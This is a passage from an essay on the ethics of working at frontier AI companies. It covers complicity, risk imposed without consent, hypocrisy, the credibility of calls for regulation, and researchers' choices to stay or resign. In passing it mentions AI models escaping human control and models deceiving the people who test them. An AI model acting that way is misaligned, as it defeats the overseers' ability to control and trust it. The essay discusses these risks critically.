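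Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make blame depend on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much the helper contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Responsibility requires that the helper acted voluntarily, and knew, or could and should have known, both that the act might contribute and that the main act was wrong. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes this as a formula:

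blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a good deal to the robbery, but has no responsibility for doing so and therefore no blame. In the following example, the badness of the wrong is 10 and all the numbers are invented:

| Employee of an AI company | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
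|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains new models and fears the result | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Trains new models and wants to win whatever the risk | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Tests models for danger | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Keeps the accounts and has heard little about the risk | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |

These figures measure blame without counting the good the employee does. The tester in the third row may do far more good than harm and be right to stay.

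Because responsibility depends on knowledge, a developer that warns the public about its own technology can't plead ignorance later. Rivals that stay silent are responsible too, because they could and should have known about the danger. The warning therefore takes away an excuse that the developer wasn't entitled to anyway. Commercial pressure is also a weak excuse, because a researcher whom several companies want to hire can refuse the work more easily than a bank teller can refuse an armed robber.

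### The company as principal

Complicity means helping with someone else's wrong, so the word is too mild for a company that builds a dangerous model itself. If building the model is wrong, the company is the *principal*, the one who commits the wrong.

Gardner explains the difference with a parent and a small child. A parent who locks the child in the house without food and goes away for a month has killed the child. A parent who fails to stop somebody else from poisoning the child has at most helped with a killing, because the death results from another person's wrong. So if a criminal uses a company's model to attack a hospital, the criminal is the principal and the company is at most an accessory. But if the model escapes the company's control and does the damage, the harm does not result from anyone else's wrong.

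The company would have a weak defence if it said that the model acted in ways nobody intended. Gardner allows an abnormal event to break the link between what someone does and a later death, but a developer that has spent years warning about models escaping human control can hardly call such an escape abnormal.

Gardner thinks it is a mistake to start with the wrongs that will exist anyway and only then ask about one's own part in them, because those wrongs consist of what particular people do. He sees this mistake in discussions of the arms trade, where it makes each dealer look like a tiny cog in a huge machine. Builders often talk the same way, as though the race were the real wrongdoer and each company only a small part of it.

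The people who make a company's plan share the role of principal. Lepora and Goodin write in their summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), that people who jointly commit a wrong each bear full responsibility for it. If ten directors approve a reckless release, each is fully responsible. This is harsher than Glover's principle, by which each of the hundred bandits causes a hundredth of the harm. The position of the staff is less clear. A getaway driver is as much a bank robber as the person holding the gun, and a leading researcher who has made the company's plan their own may be in a similar position, though the accountant is not.

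### Risk imposed on people who never agreed

A developer of advanced AI may endanger everyone alive, and almost none of them have had a say. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. A 10% chance of extinction would mean 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today.

People impose risks on one another all the time, for instance by driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because most people travel by road, the law limits how they drive, and insurers compensate the injured. Developing advanced AI could also work to everyone's advantage, if it brings the benefits Amodei expects. But the danger is far larger than that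 of driving, and no insurer could compensate anyone for extinction.

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for building superintelligence is that somebody else may build it. He doesn't think that benefits such as new medicines currently justify the risk. Builders who agree with him have to show that the people they endanger would be in more danger if the builders didn't take part.

Even if a builder can show that taking part makes everyone safer, an emergency permits only what it requires. A passenger who takes the wheel from a drunk bus driver makes everyone on board safer and doesn't need to hold a vote first. But he may only pull over and wait for the police, not drive on to a destination of his choosing and collect the fares. Builders who rely on an emergency need to explain why they can't stop and to whom they would hand over control. Unlike the passenger, they have also had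 years to ask the people affected.

A defender of building can object that no large project has ever had everyone's consent. People who are dying of diseases that AI might help to cure haven't consented to a pause either. This is a good reason not to demand unanimity, but it doesn't show that a company may decide alone, since legislatures exist partly to settle questions that affect everyone and on which people disagree. A legislature could permit building as well as forbid it, and a builder with that permission would have a much better answer to the charge of imposing risk.

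### The lesser evil and clean hands

The usual reply to all these objections is that a wrong can be justified if it prevents a greater one. Gardner imagines kidnappers who order their captive to torture one innocent person to death, and who will torture a hundred if the captive refuses. He thinks the captive would be justified in obeying, and infers that every wrong could be justified in some imaginable case.

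Builders have a weaker case than the captive, who knows what will happen and gains nothing. A builder relies on a forecast about its rivals and may become very rich. Under Gardner's condition about motives, a builder can cite its rivals' wrongs only if it builds in order to avoid them. Carlsmith gives "I want to be part of the action" as an example of a bad reason for building that can be concealed by the claim that others will build anyway.

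A company with mixed motives is harder to judge. One can ask what it does when safety and profit conflict, and whether it would slow down if its main rival became as careful as it is. If it would find another reason to continue, the fear of careless rivals never influenced its decisions much.

A lesser evil is still an evil even when it is justified, and Lepora and Goodin think it more honest to admit this than to claim pure intentions. Unlike a company that sees nothing to regret, one that regards its work as a regrettable necessity has reason to put money and senior people into finding ways to end that necessity.

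Critics say that people who refuse to take part care more about keeping their own hands clean than about those who suffer as a result. Williams replies that this charge of squeamishness adds nothing to the argument, because it treats Jim's reluctance to kill as merely an unpleasant feeling, and Jim would see it that way only if he already accepted the utilitarian's answer.

In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, Hill (1991) asks why anyone should denounce an injustice when the people responsible won't listen and the protester may suffer for it. Some people admire such protests, while others see in them a self-righteous wish to appear pure. Hill defends them as a way to dissociate oneself from a wrong, especially one done by a group one belongs to. An employee whose company speaks and acts in the name of its staff may therefore have a reason to object or leave, even if doing so changes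 nothing.

*What's the point of protest* (2023) is more sceptical. It gives the integrity that the 2003 protesters preserved no weight against the roughly 300,000 people killed by the violence of the Iraq War. That comparison seems right, but the protesters did not have to choose between their integrity and those lives. Someone who could have stopped the war by keeping quiet would have faced that choice.

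*Symbolic Value* (Adams, 1997) explores such a conflict through the German pastor Dietrich Bonhoeffer. In June 1940, Bonhoeffer was in a café with his friend Eberhard Bethge when the loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. The other customers jumped up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute and whispered to Bethge to raise his arm too, because they would now have to run risks for very different things. He later joined the conspiracy against Hitler, and the Nazis executed him.

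Adams would like the story better if Bonhoeffer had not saluted. He thinks a large part of virtue is being for good things and against bad ones, which people do partly through what they say and refuse to say. But refusing to salute would have been irresponsible if Bonhoeffer had a unique chance to overthrow the regime by posing as a Nazi. If resistance was hopeless, refusing might have been the best way left to oppose the regime.

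The less a person can achieve by taking part, the stronger the reason to refuse. Builders who defend their work by their influence on rivals or governments are in Bonhoeffer's position only if they have that influence. If they have tried for years and changed nothing, they can no longer dismiss refusal as an empty gesture, because they have no better alternative to offer.

### The same fears, different choices

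Several people at Anthropic agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Before he joined, Carlsmith wrote that the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He added that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster, that no company has an adequate plan, and that everyone who works at Anthropic should face this.

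He joined to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which he thought might be the most useful thing he could do. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can study dangerous behaviour in its own models, share the evidence, and support regulation. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he doesn't think his choice depends on Anthropic doing more good than harm. He writes that someone who joins a harmful organisation should normally expect to strengthen it, though a particular person's work may have the opposite effect.

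Carlsmith also says what might make him leave Anthropic. He negotiated the right to publish freely about AI, except that the company must approve what he writes about his own work there. If he could no longer write what he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. If he decided that joining was a mistake, he would aim to admit it and quit. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race even if no one else does, and he isn't as confident as he'd like to be that it would.

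These conditions are unusually candid, but only the one about writing is specific enough for an outsider to check. He doesn't say what event would show that Anthropic should drop out, or that he would resign if it then didn't. It would be easier to hold him to a more specific commitment, such as resigning if the company released a model that had failed its own safety tests.

Jacob Coxon made the opposite choice in September 2026 and left the industry, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. He also said that private companies should not be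 deciding alone whether to develop such capabilities.

Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns* that Coxon urged researchers elsewhere to ask whether they should carry on with their work because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions.

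Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him but stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He said developers kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

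Stanciuc sees this as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to think that stopping alone would give the lead to whoever is least worried. This fairly describes what they believe, but it applies to companies. An employee can leave without stopping the company, and Coxon's departure shows that the trap doesn't hold every individual.

Besides ending his own part in the work, Coxon's resignation drew attention to his warning. Huamani (2026) reports in *Gambling with our lives* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. They also prompted Hubinger and Marks to speak publicly, and the positions those two held made the warning harder to dismiss. Amodei published his call to slow down later the same week, though nobody has shown that Coxon prompted it. Coxon had this effect partly because he had a job to resign from. Most later resignations will attract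 less attention, as will most by people who have no public support from others.

### Safety work and work that raises capabilities

Part of the disagreement may reflect the jobs these people had. Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger, Marks and Carlsmith worked on how models behave and how people can oversee them. It could be right for Coxon to leave and for the others to stay if people who fear the technology should not speed it up but may help make it safer. Coxon evidently held a stricter view, since he left the industry when he could have looked for a safety job.

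80,000 Hours advises that taking a job that does serious direct harm is a mistake in the great majority of cases, even if the benefits seem larger. Its reasons include the risk of misjudging the benefits and the duty to respect other people's rights. Its advice on working at leading AI companies is more mixed and depends heavily on the role. It treats safety research very differently from work that mainly advances capabilities.

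Safety work differs from capability work, but the line between them is hard to draw. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. The method made models better behaved, and it also helped turn them into products that millions of people wanted. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic see no inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. By that reasoning, almost any advance counts as safety work. The executives concede that when a more powerful model strays, the consequences can be worse.

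One rough test is whether the work would still be worth doing if every company stopped training larger models. Research into how existing models reach their answers would pass, but work that makes the next, larger model stable enough to train would not, whatever the team is called. It also matters who can use the results. A method that the company publishes can make its rivals' models safer, while one that it keeps secret mostly helps it compete.

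Safety staff can contribute a great deal to a release without training the model. If a company won't release a model until they approve it, their approval is essential, which in Lepora and Goodin's terms increases their contribution. It also lets them stop the release. Their role can therefore be among the most blameworthy in the company or among the most useful, depending on whether they ever refuse approval. If they can't refuse, the company benefits from their reputation and they get little in return.

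### What staying has to achieve

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which can be useful because it keeps critics inside long enough to change something. Critics are also more persuasive when managers believe they might leave.

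The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave an organisation, and they may not notice that their exit deprives it of its most forceful critics. If every researcher who feared extinction left the AI companies, the remaining staff would on average be less worried and less inclined to object.

Hirschman also described how staying can go wrong. Some officials in Lyndon Johnson's government opposed the Vietnam War and stayed to argue against it. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, expecting their objections without having to act on them. The dissenters eased their consciences, and the government could feel it had heard the other side. An AI company that employs many worried researchers, and lets them say so in public, may be listening to them or may have turned them into official dissenters too.

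He noticed a further problem with organisations whose harm people cannot escape by leaving. As such an organisation gets worse, its members become more convinced that they must stay to prevent even greater harm, even though there is less evidence that staying works. A researcher who feared AI a little in 2023 and a great deal in 2026 could have found more reason to stay each year.

Someone who stays can predict what staying will achieve. Without a prediction, any result can look like a reason to stay another year. Suppose a researcher expects to change one in four of the important decisions she argues about. If she then loses ten arguments in a row, she should doubt her estimate, because a run like that would happen only about 6% of the time if the estimate were right. This test can miss some of her influence, because managers may drop bad plans they expect her to object to, and she would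 never hear about them.

Other people's assessments would help too, because the person deciding has a lot to lose by leaving. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At that price, an employee with one hundred-thousandth of the company holds $20 million in shares, and a safety decision that cut the share price by a tenth would cost that employee $2 million. Few people can be sure that such a sum doesn't affect their judgement, even if they never think about the money.

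Carlsmith acknowledges the problem. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave and could bear a fall in the value of Anthropic's shares. He told readers who questioned him that he would accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for himself and his family, and might give them up later. An employee could go further by taking only a salary or by making a binding promise to donate the shares. Donating them removes the personal gain but leaves some of the bias, because someone planning to fund good causes still wants the shares to be worth more.

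Loyalty and friendship may matter as much as money. People who spend every day with colleagues who think the company does good will probably drift towards that view, as Carlsmith fears he might. He wrote down his opinions before he joined and planned to keep talking to people who disagree with him. Adams warns that someone who stops voicing their opposition may begin to wonder whether it was ever real. Critics outside the companies have biases too, since their friendships, reputations and sometimes salaries depend on their opinions, though they don't usually have $20 million at stake.

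Employees can also speak out together. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026 and had more than 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By mid-September it had 1,386. Some signers went beyond the text, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Others wanted less. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause.

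The signers asked the American government to act but committed themselves to nothing. None of them promised to refuse a task, turn down shares, or leave if the companies ignored the danger. That made the statement easy to sign, and probably explains how chief executives and junior engineers could agree on it.

A joint threat to leave would be a much stronger form of voice, because a company can replace one researcher in a few months but not several hundred. Each employee could pledge to resign only if enough others did, so that nobody gave up a career for a symbolic protest. Smaller efforts have sometimes worked. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military contract for analysing drone footage, roughly a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought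 back Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. *Pacing the Frontier* has nearly twice as many signers as the OpenAI threat, but they are spread across several companies, and some of them are the executives who would receive the threat.

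## Hypocrisy and the credibility of the call

The chief executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow AI down, but continued to run the companies that speed it up. People who call this hypocrisy may mean that the executives break their own principles, that they have no right to make demands of others, or that they don't mean what they say. One of these charges can be true while the others are false. For example, a father who smokes and begs his children never to start breaks his own principles but means what he says.

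### Before the rule exists

Diane Abbott, a left-wing Labour MP who opposed private education, sent her son to an expensive private school in 2003. She called her decision indefensible and inconsistent with her principles. The philosopher Adam Swift, who published *How Not to Be a Hypocrite* that year, defended her, at least if she only wanted to avoid inadequate state schools. His *How Not to Defend Private Schools* argues for abolishing private schools because they are bad for the 93% of people who don't attend them. But he thinks that people who would vote for abolition can consistently use a private school if the state schools open to them are inadequate and they only want an education that is good enough.

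*School choice and the burdens of justice* (Clayton and Stevens, 2004) sets out Swift's reasoning. Suppose the local state school gives a child an education worth 50 points, and the private school one worth 80. If nobody could opt out, keen pupils and parents would return to the state school and raise its value to 60. A parent who votes to abolish private schools is offering to accept 60 instead of 80, but using the state school today means accepting 50. Swift sees no reason why the parent should accept 10 points less because other people won't vote for a fair system.

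The permission covers only a school that is good enough. If 60 is good enough, the parent may look for a school worth about 60, but not one worth 80. Tes' *A guide to the moral maze of education* reports that Swift doubts any child is so clever that only a school like Winchester would keep him from going astray. *The Morality of School Choice*, Swift's summary of the book, concludes that most parents who choose private schools are not justified in doing so.

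A developer that wants a general slowdown can reason in the same way. Under a common rule it would slow down but keep its place among its rivals, whereas if it slowed down alone it would lose that place. Swift's argument would justify building fast enough to keep the place it would have had under the rule, but not to pull ahead. A company that wants to lead needs a different justification, such as the influence that Amodei thinks a leader has over the others. Swift's argument is also weaker for a company than for a parent, because parents owe their own children special care and a company has no such duty to its market share.

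Clayton and Stevens think Swift is too lenient with parents who choose private schools. They imagine Ron, who believes that burglary is unjust but accepts stolen goods because an unjust society has left his family without enough. He then learns that the burglars steal mainly from people who are worse off than he is, and he accepts the goods anyway. Parents who can afford school fees are rarely among the people society treats worst, and when they opt out of state schools they make things worse for children who are. A race to build AI also puts most of its risk on people who own no shares in the companies involved.

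They also object to the idea that nobody owes more than a fair share. Fifty children are in danger at sea, and five people on the beach could row out to them. Four refuse. If the fifth owes only a fifth of the effort, she can push the boat a few yards and go home, which is absurd. Her complaint about unfairness is against the other four, and the children still need her. This example depends on one person being able to launch the boat. If it took all five, pushing alone would achieve nothing, and the argument would return to premise 3 of the conditional defence. In Gan's model of three laboratories, which falls between these two cases, a laboratory that nearly halted on its own achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would.

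In *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen asked a similar question about rich people who believe in equality and keep their money. He included himself, since he had a good income and gave away only a fraction of it. Cohen did not doubt that such people really believe in equality, because people often do what they think is wrong. But he was puzzled by those who say their conduct is in line with their belief.

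He argued that they need a justification but often have only an excuse. An excuse concedes that one should have acted differently and asks for less blame, whereas a justification shows that one did not have to act differently. The conditional defence is meant as a justification, so a chief executive who says "we ought to stop, but our investors would never stand for it" has abandoned that defence and is offering an excuse.

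Whether someone can justify not following a rule they call for depends on why they want it. Suppose a country has 80 million poor people and 20 million rich ones, and a rich woman hates the division between them. If she gives her money away, the country will be just as divided, so she can consistently keep it. But if she hates inequality because it is unjust, she is keeping the proceeds of what she calls an injustice when she could use them to help its victims. A builder who objects to the field's overall speed is in the first position, while one who thinks that building AI wrongs the people it endangers is in the second, along with Hedberg's slave-owning abolitionist.

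Cohen considered one defence from Thomas Nagel, who held that the state may reasonably tax people to help the poor even though it would be unreasonable to expect them to give the same amount voluntarily. Nagel's first reason was that deciding to give is a burden on the will. In reply, Cohen imagined a ballot paper placed next to a bank order for the sum that the Equality Party would take in tax. The vote counts only if it decides the election, and the bank order takes effect only if the party loses. Both would cost the voter the same amount and require the same stroke of the pen, so someone who would cast the vote can't refuse to sign the order on the grounds that signing is too hard.

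Nagel's other reason was that people who give alone fall behind those who don't give. Cohen thought this had some substance. When everyone pays a tax, no child stands out, but if Molly's father gives his money away by himself, he has to explain why Johnny has a new bicycle and she doesn't.

The same division is useful for companies. Some restraints, such as paying outside auditors or protecting employees who report dangers, burden a company about equally whether or not its rivals adopt them. A company that asks for a law requiring these has little reason to wait for the law before adopting them. A three-month delay before using a new model is different, because much of the burden comes from competing with rivals that don't delay.

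Cohen's rich egalitarians also say that they keep their money to help the cause, since it gets them invited to parties where they can lobby the police commissioner. He found this more believable where politics is less democratic, and so more in the United States than in Britain. He did not decide whether it ever justified keeping the money. Companies make a similar claim about the influence they gain by building what they say should be stopped, and by Cohen's reasoning that claim becomes weaker as outsiders gain other ways to influence the law.

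### The standing to criticise

Rivals who hear a builder call for restraint may reply "Who are you to talk?" This challenges the builder's standing, its moral authority to criticise others or make demands of them. R. Jay Wallace explained the force of such replies in a 2010 article, *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons*. Blame exposes people to resentment and disapproval, which everyone has an interest in avoiding. Those who blame others therefore commit themselves to examining their own conduct just as critically. Hypocrites fail to do this, treating their own interest in escaping disapproval as more important than other people's, and so deny that everyone has equal moral standing.

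Saying one thing and doing another does not always make someone a hypocrite, since Isserow and Klein point out that people also change their minds or give in to weakness. On Wallace's view, the important feature of hypocrisy is that hypocrites make an exception for themselves. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) explains their loss of standing in the same way.

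A builder who says "what we are all doing is dangerous, so pass a law that binds us too" makes no exception for itself. It may not be blaming anyone, just as a driver can campaign for a lower speed limit without accusing other drivers. So Wallace's account does not apply to a builder that only calls for a common rule.

The charge of hypocrisy applies to much of what builders say alongside their call to stop. Most admit that they are building but do not admit fault, because they think their rivals' behaviour justifies them. If everyone has equal standing, the rivals can use the same justification, so a company that relies on it can't condemn them for building in response. If it wants to call them reckless, it has to point to something it does differently, such as more careful testing, and let outsiders make the comparison.

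Admitting a fault does not always restore the standing to blame others. Cohen argued elsewhere that people can also lose that standing by being involved in the wrong they condemn, even if they never committed it. A company whose product launches made its competitors hurry is badly placed to blame them for hurrying, however frank it is about its own speed. Confession without effort is also suspect on Wallace's account, because a person who confesses to the same thing every year and changes nothing has hardly examined their conduct.

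If developers lose standing by building the technology they criticize, that gives their rivals a reason to resent the criticism, but it gives a legislature no reason to reject the proposed law. The people the technology endangers have full standing to make the same demand.

### What conduct can be evidence of

An argument doesn't become unsound because a hypocrite makes it. If a company claims that its models can deceive the people who test them, the truth of that claim depends on the models, not on what the company builds next. Anyone who can examine the evidence should do so and ignore who presented it.

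Outsiders often can't examine the evidence, so the public has to decide whether to trust the speaker, and conduct is a clue to what the speaker believes. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, illustrate this with mushrooms. Someone who eats a mushroom gives you a better reason to think it is safe than someone who merely says so. If a man says a mushroom is poisonous but keeps eating it, either he doesn't believe what he says or he is starving and has nothing else to eat. Someone who offers the conditional defence is asking the public to accept something like the second explanation.

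Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied a campaign for home solar panels in 56 Connecticut towns between 2012 and 2015. Each town had a volunteer organiser, and the third or so who bought panels through the campaign themselves recruited 38% more residents than the others. Keener organisers might have been more likely both to buy panels and to recruit their neighbours. To rule this out, the researchers used the fact that some organisers' roofs were unsuitable for panels, which has nothing to do with keenness. The effect remained, at about 27 extra installations per town.

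The researchers then ran experiments online to find out why. They told 200 people about an organiser who either had or had not installed panels. On a seven-point scale, people's willingness to install panels averaged 5.06 if the organiser had installed them and 3.97 if not. In a second experiment, 399 people also learned what the organiser had said about solar power in private. These private views mattered far more than the panels. Willingness averaged 4.89 when an organiser without panels privately believed in them, and only 2.46 when one *with* panels privately did not. In a third experiment, with 1,206 people, the organiser's conduct had a smaller effect on four less common habits, including wearing a mask when ill and buying only used goods.

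Audiences seem to care about hypocrisy mainly as a sign that the speaker doesn't believe what it says. A builder that can show by other means that its fear is real may therefore lose little credibility by building. But if its private remarks contradict its public ones, it can't make up for them with good conduct.

Climate researchers face a similar problem because many of them fly a great deal. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber surveyed about 3,000 Americans on a fictional expert who advises an audience to save energy, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016). In some versions, a question from the audience reveals that the expert flies all over the world or has a large house that uses a lot of energy. The house hurt the expert's credibility more than the flights did, and buying carbon offsets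 repaired only part of the damage. On a scale from −1 to +1, credibility was 0.55 when the expert had a modest energy bill and 0.00 when the bill was high.

In a follow-up study, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019), the expert also recommended a public policy, such as a carbon tax, which is closer to a builder's call for a law. Among 3,646 people, a high energy bill lowered his credibility from 0.51 to 0.07, or 22% of the length of the scale. Support for most of the policies fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, or 5% of its length. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

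In another survey, 1,772 people rated an expert who used to fly everywhere but now flew only twice a year about as credible as one who had never flown much. A company that started to hold back might also regain trust quickly, although the surveys measured only immediate reactions.

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan and her colleagues, argues that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a wrong suggests that one doesn't commit it, so hypocrites gain a reputation they haven't earned. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the paper's five studies. In the first, 619 people read about characters who condemned wrongs such as doping in a track team or cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they did not know how that character behaved. In the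 second, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than a plain statement of innocence did. In the third, people thought worse of someone who downloaded music illegally and condemned the practice than of someone who did it and lied about it.

The fourth study, the most relevant to builders, included "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants rated them no worse than people who did the same thing without condemning it. In the last study, hypocrites who confessed to a different but equally serious wrong were not forgiven.

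AI companies build AI openly, so in this respect they resemble honest hypocrites. But the admission only puts them level with companies that build in silence, and it has to concern the thing they condemn. A company that condemns racing would need to admit something like "our last release made our rivals speed up", not just "we have made mistakes".

These findings apply only in part to companies. The participants judged individuals, mostly in short invented stories, and few of those individuals had competitors who would benefit from their restraint, as a runner's rivals would if the runner refused drugs. A solar organiser loses nothing to the neighbours by going first. People who accept that a scientist has to fly for work may also accept that a company has to keep up with its rivals. But Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people see a failure to act on one's words as more intentional and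 more self-interested when the person is competent, and a company that employs some of the world's best engineers can expect to be judged in the same way.

A call for a law depends more on persuading legislators than on persuading the public, and Indiana University notes that researchers don't know whether a scientist's private behaviour affects lawmakers. Attari and colleagues cite evidence that legislators respond more to organised activists than to public opinion. A company's lobbyists may therefore affect its proposal's chances more than its reputation does.

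### Two companies that asked for a law

ExxonMobil had publicly supported a tax on carbon emissions since 2009. In 2021 Keith McCoy, a senior lobbyist for the company in Washington, said on a video call that the tax was not going to happen and that supporting it gave ExxonMobil a "talking point". He thought he was speaking to a recruiter, but the man worked for Unearthed, the investigative unit of Greenpeace UK, and Channel 4 News broadcast the recording that June. McCoy apologised, and Darren Woods, the chief executive, said the comments did not represent ExxonMobil's position and repeated its support for a price on carbon.

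Millions of viewers were now in the position of the people in Kraft-Todd's second experiment, who learned what the organiser said in private. But people within a company can disagree, and one lobbyist's cynicism doesn't prove that Woods was insincere. ExxonMobil also had ordinary business reasons to prefer a predictable tax to a patchwork of regulations. The recording did show that someone who expected the tax to fail could work comfortably for a company that endorsed it. Companies that want a rule and companies that only want to look supportive behave alike until the rule has a real chance of being adopted, as the payoff tables showed for developers.

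A month later Jacek Olczak, the chief executive of Philip Morris International, urged the British government to ban cigarettes within a decade. He told the *Mail on Sunday* that the government should treat them like petrol cars, whose sale it then planned to end in 2030. His company, which makes Marlboro, sold more than 600 billion cigarettes worldwide that year.

Health campaigners were scornful of Philip Morris's call for a ban on cigarettes. The firm was buying Vectura, a British company that develops inhalers for lung disease, and needed to look respectable. It had also spent billions of dollars on heated tobacco, which would stay on sale under a ban. Imperial Brands and Japan Tobacco sold most of the cigarettes in Britain, so they stood to lose more than Philip Morris did.

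Still, Olczak's request was better than ExxonMobil's in some respects. It had a date, and it went to a government that had the power to act and already aimed to make England smoke-free by 2030.

### Testing whether a builder means it

A test of sincerity is useful only if sincere companies pass it more often than insincere ones. Suppose half of the companies calling for restraint mean it. If every company, sincere or not, would sign a public statement, the chance that a signer is sincere is still 50%. But if 80% of the sincere companies and 20% of the others would let inspectors in, a company that does so is 80% likely to be sincere, and one that refuses is 20% likely to be sincere.

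The two cases suggest that a sincere call names conditions that somebody could meet. "We will stop when every developer in the world has stopped" is too vague for anyone to act on. If the company instead named which companies must stop, by what date, and how compliance would be verified, its rivals could meet those conditions and see whether it kept its word. Sincere people sometimes ask for unlikely things, so it also matters whether the company is trying to make them more likely.

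Lobbying is the best evidence of whether a company means its public call for a law. A company that wants a law will spend money and political favours on it, and will object when its trade association fights it. Outsiders can check this only partly, because American companies have to disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they took. A company could make its call more credible by publishing the amendments it asked for.

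Outside checking does more than any statement, and a company that asks for inspection of everyone can begin with itself.

A company that makes this call should also give something up now, because a promise to act later requires no sacrifice yet. If Philip Morris had stopped selling Marlboro in Britain the week Olczak spoke, smokers would probably have switched to another brand, as the company would have argued. But it could have stopped opening new markets for cigarettes or given up some advertising, and lost far less than it would by leaving the business. The sacrifice has to be large compared with the company's gain in reputation, so a $1 million donation from a company worth hundreds of billions would be too small.

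Finally, the rule should require the speaker to give up something they value. A ban on all tobacco would have tested Olczak far more severely than a ban on cigarettes. In AI, a rule that froze every company's models at their present level would formally restrict the leading company but would in practice protect its lead. If that company proposed the rule, it would be more convincing if it also offered to give up part of its lead.

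No single test is conclusive. A clever company could pass the easiest ones for show, and a sincere company may fail some because it is clumsy at lobbying or has trade secrets it can't show to inspectors.

### When the rule suits the company

A company may pass most of these tests and still stand to profit from the rule it asks for. David Sacks raised this suspicion when he accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how bans on Sunday alcohol sales gained support from both Baptists, who made the moral argument against drink, and bootleggers, who profited by selling it illegally when the shops were shut. A builder that warns of disaster while asking for rules that only large companies can afford may be playing both roles.

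A more recent case is the American tobacco law of 2009, which let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Altria, which sells Marlboro in the United States, supported it. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the biggest one. They had a point, but the leading anti-smoking groups, which had no market share to protect, also supported the law.

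A rule isn't bad just because a supporter stands to gain from it. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, backed international limits on them. Critics pointed out that it was well placed to sell the substitutes. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the next year, and the ozone layer is now recovering. The treaty would have protected people from ultraviolet light just as well even if DuPont's motive had been purely commercial.

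A company that profits from a rule will also be less tempted to break it or lobby for its repeal. The danger is that its interests may differ from the public's on details such as who needs a licence, what counts as a dangerous model, and which existing products are exempt. Legislators can accept the company's general argument and have the rule drafted by people with no commercial interest in it. If the company withdraws its support after losing its exemption, they will know that the exemption was what it wanted.

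## Nuclear scientists who built the bomb and opposed it

The physicists who built the first nuclear weapons had no commercial stake in them, so it is easier to believe that their calls for restraint were sincere. Many of them defended their work much as AI companies do, by saying that somebody worse would otherwise build the technology first. Enough is now public about the German and Soviet programmes to check that forecast.

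### Szilard's plan for secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began looking for a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up sets off others. He feared from the start that it could make a bomb. To gain some control over his ideas, he patented them and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. His British colleagues suspected that he was after money (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976).

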